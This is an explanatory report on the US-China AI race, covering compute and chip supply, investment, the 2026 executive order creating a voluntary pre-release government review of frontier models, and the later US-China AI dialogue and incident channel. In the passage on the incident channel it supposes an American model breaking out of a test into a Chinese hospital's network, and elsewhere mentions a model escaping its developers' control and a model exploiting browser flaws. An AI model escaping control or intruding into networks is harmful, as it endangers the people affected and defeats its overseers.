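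Whether a few months is "a lot" depends on what the leader can do in that time. A company that is six months ahead can win customers, and a government can fix its software before others learn to break it, but the advantage soon runs out. In November, only seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* an offline experiment in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by analyzing security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

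One commentator, Parekh (2026), suggested in *AI* in late November that the American lead could widen again, to nine months, because Washington and the American companies were acting at the same time against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and the copying of models.

### Chips and data centers

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes fewer chips, and each is less powerful.

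The largest data centers show the same imbalance. One of China's biggest is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Researchers at Epoch AI used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, and estimated how much power the buildings could use without overheating. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concludes from that estimate and Huawei's chip sales that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing different makes of chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

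The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

China has enough buildings and electricity. At the end of 2026, the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds and China more than 24, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The American lead is a little over two to one in data center capacity, compared with about seven to one in AI chips.

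Estimates of China's AI computing power are uncertain, and more likely too low than too high. Federal Reserve (2026) notes on AI computing data treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because those figures cover only verified systems. Smugglers have also brought Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that these chips were equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

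Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which do not count toward China's total. In 2026 they will have remote use of about a million H100-equivalents, more than ten times as many as at Horinger, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report. But the world has about 44 million, judging by figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), so adding the rented chips would raise China's share by only two or three percentage points.

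America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models, so Chinese developers must be getting more out of each chip, copying more, or both. The difference also explains how Trump and PolitiFact's experts could describe the same race so differently.

### Money and use

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which summarizes Stanford's annual AI Index. Private investment understates Chinese spending, because the state pays for much of it. Stanford's researchers estimate that Chinese government funds have put about $184 billion into AI companies since 2000, which is still less than American private investment in 2025 alone.

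Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

There is no comparable evidence that American models are more widely used. Experts told Tuquero that figures on which models companies prefer are generally unreliable. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million users a month, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and low prices help Chinese models abroad. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. China leads in scientific publications, citations and patents on AI, according to Stanford HAI, though American patents are more influential.

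### Other countries

Almost all notable AI models come from the two countries Trump named. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of the institute's annual report, gives lower totals of 50 and 31 but also lists the others: five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and Britain. Together, those four countries produced eight models, fewer than the 11 from the Chinese company Alibaba alone.

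A count of models doesn't measure their quality, but a single French model is unlikely to be excellent because of the computing power that training requires. Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power that developers have used to train frontier models.

If the United States has received 72% of computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, the rest of the world has received about 18%, more than China. But dozens of countries share that 18%, and American companies own some of the data centers there. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputers, but in May 2025 Epoch AI described them as marginal in large clusters of AI chips.

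Britain and the European Union look stronger in venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives these totals for AI firms in 2025:

| Where the firms are | Venture capital in AI, 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 75% |
| European Union | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
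| Britain | $13.8 billion | 5% |

Measured by venture capital, every other country, including China, is far behind the United States, and Britain is level with China. This overstates Britain's position relative to China, because venture capital excludes Chinese state money and what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits. European governments have not made up the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 worth $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The United States spent about $20.4 billion on contracts and grants over the same years.

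The Gulf states play a smaller part in AI than their publicity suggests. Saudi Arabia ranked tenth in the world for private AI investment in 2025, with $2.03 billion, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. That is less than 1% of the American figure. But some Gulf money goes into American projects. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in Stargate, the plan by OpenAI and others to spend up to $500 billion on data centers in the United States.

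Several smaller countries may be ahead of the United States in putting AI to work. The National (2026) reported that in 2025 employers sought AI skills in 4.69% of job advertisements in Singapore, 3.3% in Spain, 3% in Canada, 2.87% in the United Arab Emirates and 2.6% in the United States. Job advertisements show what employers want, so they are only a rough guide to how much employers use AI. Still, these countries do not look "way, way behind", and using AI well does not require building a frontier model.

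### Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines

Neither America nor China could have built its AI industry alone. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, South Korea about 6%, America 3% and China 1%, according to WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms. Nvidia designs its chips in California but relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them.

TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory into one unit. Epoch AI treats silicon, packaging and memory as the three critical components of a leading AI chip. South Korean companies make most of that memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

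The most advanced chip factories need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. American export controls can therefore keep China from making the best chips only as long as the Netherlands also refuses to sell China these machines.

A shock to the supply of semiconductors would hurt both countries, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States.

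Trump could reply that supplying equipment for AI is different from competing to build it. ASML has no frontier model, and the Dutch government cannot use the company's monopoly on machines to produce one. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) adds that hosting an important company or factory does not by itself give a government control over it. But the American lead Trump boasted about depends partly on these countries' cooperation. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council told Tuquero that ties with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands help the United States build AI on a large scale, and that it could lose some of its advantage by damaging its relations with other democracies.

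## Whether AI safeguards would cost America its lead

A short government review of new AI models before release would probably delay American companies by a few weeks, a small part of a lead over China that experts measure in months. Trump feared a bigger setback, and on May 21 he said he had postponed an executive order on AI because it might get in the way of the American lead. Moments later he confirmed that he had discussed safeguards with Xi. The two positions can be consistent, since a limit that binds both countries would leave the gap between them unchanged. But Trump did not give that reason, and the order he postponed would have limited American companies very little.

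### What the draft order contained

The draft leaked almost immediately, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text. Most of it was about the government's own cyber defenses. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian computer systems. They also had to help state and local authorities, as well as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities," get security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate. The Treasury was to run a clearinghouse where officials and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

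The dispute was over a voluntary review of new models. The National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, would use a classified test to help decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. In the text, the 90 days come before the release to partners, not before public release as AFP and others described, so the public might have waited longer.

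The 90-day figure is well supported. It appears in the leaked text, and *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports, citing three sources, that industry officials had tried to cut the period from 90 days to 14.

### Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg

By most accounts, David Sacks did the most to stop the order. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March but still advised him. According to Cai and colleagues, he had taken part in a review of the order that week, so officials thought he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to worry aloud that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff and "derailed" the order, a senior White House official said. He argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal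 review would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Sacks did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

The evidence that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped stop the order is weaker. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and the Washington Post reported last-minute calls from all three. Musk wrote on X, "This is false", and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, said that he and Trump spoke only afterward, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The denials could still be true, because Trump may have decided before the later calls.

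Trump may also have had reasons that had little to do with China. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives, invited on short notice, could not come to the ceremony. Trump told reporters only that the order "could have been a blocker", and did not specify what it would block or which part of it was the problem.

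The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the review would certainly have covered, had both indicated they favored it, according to Fortune (2026).

### The order Trump signed on June 2

Twelve days later, Trump signed an order with the same title and almost the same text. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had revived it with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models kept getting more powerful. Sacks joined the decisive meeting by phone on June 1. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window.

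The table compares the leaked draft with the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in the consultations | Through the director of its standards institute | Through the secretary of commerce, acting through that director |
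| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Same |
| Whether developers must take part | No | Same |
| Mandatory licensing of models | Nothing in the section authorizes it | Same |
| Defense of government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities | Directives and guidance within 30 days | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury, voluntary for companies | Same |
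| Criminal use of AI for hacking | Attorney general to give it priority | Same |

The other differences are trivial, such as writing out "United States" in the name of a hiring program. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found the same two notable changes. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

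Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who credited Sacks with shortening the window, keeping the framework voluntary, limiting it to advanced models and pushing for the clause on licensing. But the draft that Trump refused to sign already had all of these except the shorter window, so if Sacks won them, he did so before May 21. The 60 days are the only concession to speed in the new text, so they were the "blocker" unless Trump objected to something outside the text.

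NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks praised the signed order and said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. But the clause provides only that its section of the order does not authorize one, so the government can still use any other powers it has.

### The case that any delay helps China

A delay matters more when the American lead is shorter. If Chinese models were eight months behind, as the Commerce Department's testers found in May, a 90-day wait would use up more than a third of the lead, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. If they were four months behind, which was Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, the 90-day wait would use up about three quarters of the lead, and the 30-day wait about a quarter.

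That arithmetic describes the gap between models on sale, and it overstates how much a review would set America back. A developer can work on its next model while officials examine the last one, so a 30-day review delays each American release by 30 days, and the delays don't add up from one model to the next unless the reviewers fall behind, which they might. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that there had recently been six model releases in three months. They were unsure whether the government's testing center had the resources to review that many.

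A country can also benefit from a model without selling it. In June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even a six-day lead matters, because the country ahead can use those days to find and fix holes in its software (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Mast was speaking about export controls, but the review's 30 days were meant for the same purpose. A later release may even slow Chinese competitors a little, because they cannot copy a model by questioning it until they have access to it.

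The commercial cost is harder to dismiss, because a company earns little from a model it cannot yet sell widely, and impatient customers may choose a rival's, possibly a Chinese one. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Senate committee under the Democrats, called testing the most capable models a "reasonable idea". But she also saw "a potential very large cost to innovation" if the scrutiny took too long (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

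Sacks's arguments are hard to reconcile. On his podcast in May, he said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. If so, a review would have delayed those models very little. His worry about a "permanent new infrastructure in Washington" is stronger because it concerns what the review might become. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made the related point in Breaking Defense (2026) that under the signed order, a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse the "covered" label, which the NSA applies using a secret test.

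Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted much of this, including that a voluntary program could become the template for a mandatory one and that officials who help choose the trusted partners could favor some companies over others. They still thought the program was worth these risks. They argued that without a settled process, the government would keep getting access to models through back channels, and a serious AI-enabled attack would lead to rules written in a panic. Companies unsure whether the newest models were safe might hesitate to use them, which would slow the industry too.

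### What reviews have cost so far

About ten days after the signing, before the new framework was ready, a Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, on June 26, the administration approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

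That same week the White House asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". The White House cleared the launch in July, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it was delayed by weeks.

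Sacks thought even this went too far. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win the race was to be pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The two cases suggest a delay of weeks, but they are a rough guide to a voluntary review because Anthropic had no choice and OpenAI had little. On the other hand, OpenAI had let the White House preview GPT-5.6 before the request, so part of the checking overlapped with the company's own preparations and added no delay. The American lead outlasted the delays. On December 3, 2026, more than four months after the White House cleared GPT-5.6, the best closed models on sale were still about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model by Raschka's count, though nobody can say how large the gap would have been without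 the delays.

The framework that officials showed to companies in August may leave less room for such overlap. It encouraged developers to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. Testing the finished product gives a more accurate result, but the wait then comes at the end. Axios reports that "employees" would have limited access to the model during the 30 days, but does not specify whether they are the government's employees or the company's. If a company's own researchers could not use their best model for a month, the review would slow their work as well as the company's sales. The White House did not publish the framework, and basic questions remained open in September, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, including who would review the models and how to define the ones covered.

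China has a longer record of requiring safeguards. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots and similar models with the government and test them before release. They ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, at least 90 percent of which it must answer "correctly", and they screen the training data in a similar way. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on such models and turned to industrial uses. Yet in the same period, China largely caught up with the United States.

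Sheehan does not credit the rules for that, and puts more weight on talent, money and computing power. The Chinese example shows that a country can catch up despite delays of months, so 30 days seems unlikely to decide the race. Still, China might have caught up sooner without the delays. Its tests were mostly for political content, so they are a poor guide to how long a good test of hacking ability takes.

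### Limits at home and limits shared with a rival

Washington can adopt, enforce and drop a rule for American companies by itself, but only those companies bear the burden. A guardrail agreed with Xi would slow both countries equally, if at all, as long as both followed it, but American officials could not easily check whether China did. A president who cared only about the lead might therefore reject the domestic rule and want the shared one. Such a president would have objected that the order was one-sided, but Trump objected that it was a blocker and then signed it with no Chinese promise in return.

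In practice, domestic and international limits on AI depend on each other. A government can keep a promise about AI only by changing what companies in its own country do, so Bessent could hardly offer China a procedure for checking dangerous models before the United States had one. WIRED reported that the talks with Beijing had been on hold while the administration settled its domestic policy. One person familiar with the matter said the signed order freed Bessent to explore a similar international framework. By postponing the order to protect America's lead, Trump therefore also delayed the dialogue that China had announced two days earlier.

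Bessent saw no conflict between AI safeguards and America's lead. In late June he said explicitly what he had only implied in May, that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". By that reasoning, anything that badly slowed American companies would also weaken the talks. Bessent had worked to get the order signed, so he evidently did not expect it to slow the companies much.

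However, the American framework covers only closed models, and most of China's best models are open-weight. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. If Bessent offered Beijing the same terms, they would apply to the leading American models and exempt most of the leading Chinese ones.

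## What Trump said and did about AI with China after May

Trump's May 15 offer led to official talks and an agreement that the two governments would warn each other about serious AI incidents. By early December 2026, the offer had not led to any confirmed limit on the AI that either country builds or uses. Meanwhile, Trump moved away from the idea of guardrails. On September 24, hours before he met Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

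### The first official talks

Bessent had expected consultations to begin by mid-July, but they did not. On July 21 Reuters reported, citing five anonymous sources, that the two governments were planning AI talks for September. Bessent would lead the American delegation, but the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026). The Washington Examiner described the subjects as the risks of frontier models and the tensions from the race to build them.

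Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on Sunday, September 20, four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Bessent said the meeting was successful and focused on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI" (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). If that is right, four months passed between China's announcement of an intergovernmental dialogue and its first session. Bessent made the gap sound smaller by saying that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*), but he was describing a meeting about trade as well as AI.

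Bessent told Axios on September 16 that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". Later, in New York, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The Chinese account was less detailed. The commerce ministry's spokesman listed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, then mentioned AI in one sentence. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The two governments had used almost the same adjectives for their 2024 talks in Geneva, which produced no rules, so the praise is very little indication of what the new talks achieved.

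The ministry also said the AI session took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. This arrangement was practical, as the Fudan scholars had expected, and within a week the negotiators had a result for the two presidents to announce. But it also left AI as one item in a tariff negotiation, where either government could trade it for something else.

### A different argument by September

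In May, American officials debating guardrails worried mainly about hackers using a model like Mythos. By September, some of the people building AI were saying that companies should slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had scaled back his company's development too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). One Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he saw as reckless risks. A second Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%.

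Trump rejected these warnings. On Truth Social he called fears about AI a hoax, and in Ireland he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." On September 22 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. He also announced there that his government would call it "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence.

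Anyone who asked Trump about guardrails in September was therefore asking a harder question than reporters had in May. A promise to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would have hardly affected American companies, but a slowdown would have hurt them a lot, and Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

### "Exactly where it is"

In a post on the morning of September 24, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be "a big topic of discussion" with Xi but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full wording. Bloomberg took the post to mean that he expected no moves toward AI guardrails at the summit, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

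The DOJ is the Department of Justice, which prosecutes people who break federal law. This answer was more specific than any Trump gave in May, when he spoke of "the standard guardrails". It also fits his June order, which told the attorney general to prioritize cases of criminal hacking with AI. But prosecutors mostly act after the harm is done. They cannot easily reach a gang in a country that refuses to extradite its members, and they may have nobody to charge if a model does something nobody intended. This kind of guardrail also requires no cooperation with China.

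At the arrival ceremony a few hours later, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and should keep it "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he was somewhat open to setting boundaries. Trump's opening remarks were warmer than his post. He named AI among the subjects for discussion and said the two could achieve much if they focused on their common interests.

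China's readout of the Oval Office meeting, which lasted about 90 minutes, went further. In it, Xi told Trump that the two governments could keep talking about AI, including its "risks and benefits", and work together to stop people from misusing it. He said they might compete but could cooperate even more, and should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other".

Trump's claim that China shared his position had some basis if he meant that the pace of AI development should be left alone. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says both leaders had rebuffed the calls from American technology companies to slow down. If Trump meant that the two governments should take no precautions together, Xi contradicted him that same day. Trump wrote the post before their meeting, so he must have been relying on earlier conversations or on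 what his officials had told him.

Xi did not commit to much either. He named no limit that China would accept, and hardly any government would argue for AI outside human control. His request that the two countries stop guarding against each other also served a Chinese interest, because Beijing has long complained about American export controls on chips. Xi sounded more willing than Trump to discuss safeguards, but he did not offer one that Trump refused.

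#### What Trump said in the room

According to the Chinese readout, Trump also said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". These remarks sound very different from his post. By the next morning the White House had not published its own account, so China's was still the only official one.

There is good reason to doubt that these were his exact words. The readout has him saying "AI", but he had told the United Nations two days earlier that he was abandoning the term "artificial intelligence", and he used "SI" in his post that morning, so Chinese officials had at least paraphrased him.

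The substance is easier to believe. The White House announced a dialogue on the subject the following night and said its purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits", the same phrase the Chinese had attributed to Xi. Officials had probably agreed on that wording, perhaps in New York, before the leaders met. If so, they had already arranged the cooperation through Bessent, and Trump's post was for his followers.

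### The channel for AI incidents

The White House published its fact sheet on the visit at about 11:30 p.m. on Friday, September 25. Its May fact sheet had left out AI, but this one announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

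Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But by Saturday afternoon, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the agreement to both governments. In May, China's confirmation had taken four days.

In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release, and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These quotations come from *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

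| | The dialogue | The incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To warn the other government quickly about a serious incident |
| Form | Recurring talks, with the next due by November | A direct line between the two governments |
| Officials | Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks | Bessent pressed for it; neither government has said who will staff it |
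| Left undefined | Any rule or limit that the talks should produce | What counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |

The gaps in the last row matter most for the channel. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would answer an alert or what they would do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said only that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

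If an American model broke out of a test and got into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington would have to admit through the channel that an American company had lost control of a model, and reveal something about what the model can do. Beijing would face the same choice if a Chinese model got into an American network. Each government would be tempted to wait and see whether the other noticed. Both would also depend on their companies to report the incident to them.

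Still, the channel could be useful if an incident is too big to hide. Edelman and Xiao had both described cases in which an AI system malfunctions and the other country mistakes the result for an attack. The government whose system malfunctioned would want to explain itself, and it could do so without trusting the other government. The two countries also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may matter more if the malfunctioning system is a weapon.

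The channel is less useful for the purpose Bessent gave in May, keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. An alert might warn Beijing that a gang had stolen an American model, but it would not stop the theft or stop anyone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. China's phrase about jointly preventing misuse is closer to Bessent's purpose, but neither government has said how it would prevent misuse.

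The channel is a guardrail only in a broad sense of the word. It might keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not restrict what anyone may build or release. So Trump did not quite contradict himself by saying on Thursday that he wanted no new guardrails and letting his officials announce the channel on Friday.

Other officials set limits on what the United States would accept. Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the country was committed to dialogue but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. That would rule out a treaty supervised by an international body, but not a private understanding between two governments, which was all that Trump had suggested in May.

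### Whether China agreed to say "super intelligence"

In its fact sheet on Friday night, the White House also said that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The evidence for this is weak. Earlier that day, Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the new name and that everyone at Thursday night's state dinner had agreed with it.

China's foreign ministry said on Saturday that it "respects" Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Eight weeks later, Xi still used the term "artificial intelligence" in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders.

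Trump's reports of Xi's compliments in May had raised similar doubt. This time his version also appeared in an official document, and the Chinese then declined to confirm it in full.

The name also has a practical drawback. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and nobody has announced one. When the word is applied to all AI, it is unclear how serious an "SI incident" must be. The term could refer to a model escaping its developers' control or a chatbot leaking a customer's records.

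### How much analysts thought the summit had changed

Analysts mostly described the AI results as small but worth having. Some analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the new channel would matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also put the channel at the top of the summit's results. The other results were modest and included a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo.

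CBS News found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The analysts are probably right, because officials who meet every couple of months learn whom to call. American and Chinese AI officials lacked such contacts for most of the two years after Geneva.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News why she did not expect much more. Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have said that AI is valuable for global competition, and "that makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same report thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might lead to closer ties as AI spreads.

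Kreps's argument is close to the one Trump gave Bret Baier in May, when he doubted that competitors would announce guardrails on themselves. The September results support both of them so far, since the two governments agreed only to things that would not set either back in the AI race.

### Promises from American companies

Trump accepted some new precautions at home five days after writing that he wanted to leave AI where it was. On September 29 he and several American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external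 auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These promises are more definite than anything the two governments have agreed on, because they have deadlines and an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. They are also one-sided, since no Chinese company has made the same promises to Trump and he did not wait for Xi to offer them.

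That is roughly the reverse of what he suggested on the plane in May, when he spoke of guardrails that the two countries might adopt together. The result was a set of voluntary precautions for American companies and an exchange of information with China. The American precautions could still help the talks, since Bessent wants to compare how each country tests its models and now has more to compare.

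### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on November 19 in Shenzhen, China, where Xi was hosting the leaders of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies. That morning, Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that "we have to be very careful in managing" them. He then said that the United States would oppose regulation that would "control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

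As in May, reports differ on one word of Trump's answer. IANS, an Indian news agency working from White House pool reports, reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report, uses "globalist" instead of "robust", as does *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı.

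"Robust regulation" would include strict American laws, while "globalist regulation" means only rules from abroad. The two words sound alike in a noisy hall, but "globalist" is much more likely. Two agencies heard "globalist," and it matches what Trump told the United Nations and what Kratsios wrote in September. It is also easier to reconcile with the accord Trump had just signed with American companies.

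Neither version mentions China. The speech did not withdraw the offer of May 15, since a president can oppose global rules and still want a bilateral understanding with Beijing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. The contrast is real, but part of it arises because Trump was discussing rules for all countries while Xi was discussing coordination between two.

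Xi did not sound especially cautious about AI in his remarks to APEC either, calling AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urging members to use AI to upgrade their industries. He kept his warnings for his private meeting with Trump. He asked the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account as summarized in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

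According to the ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". In September the Chinese had attributed the word "AI" to him, so Beijing evidently decided to use his own term this time. The account does not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

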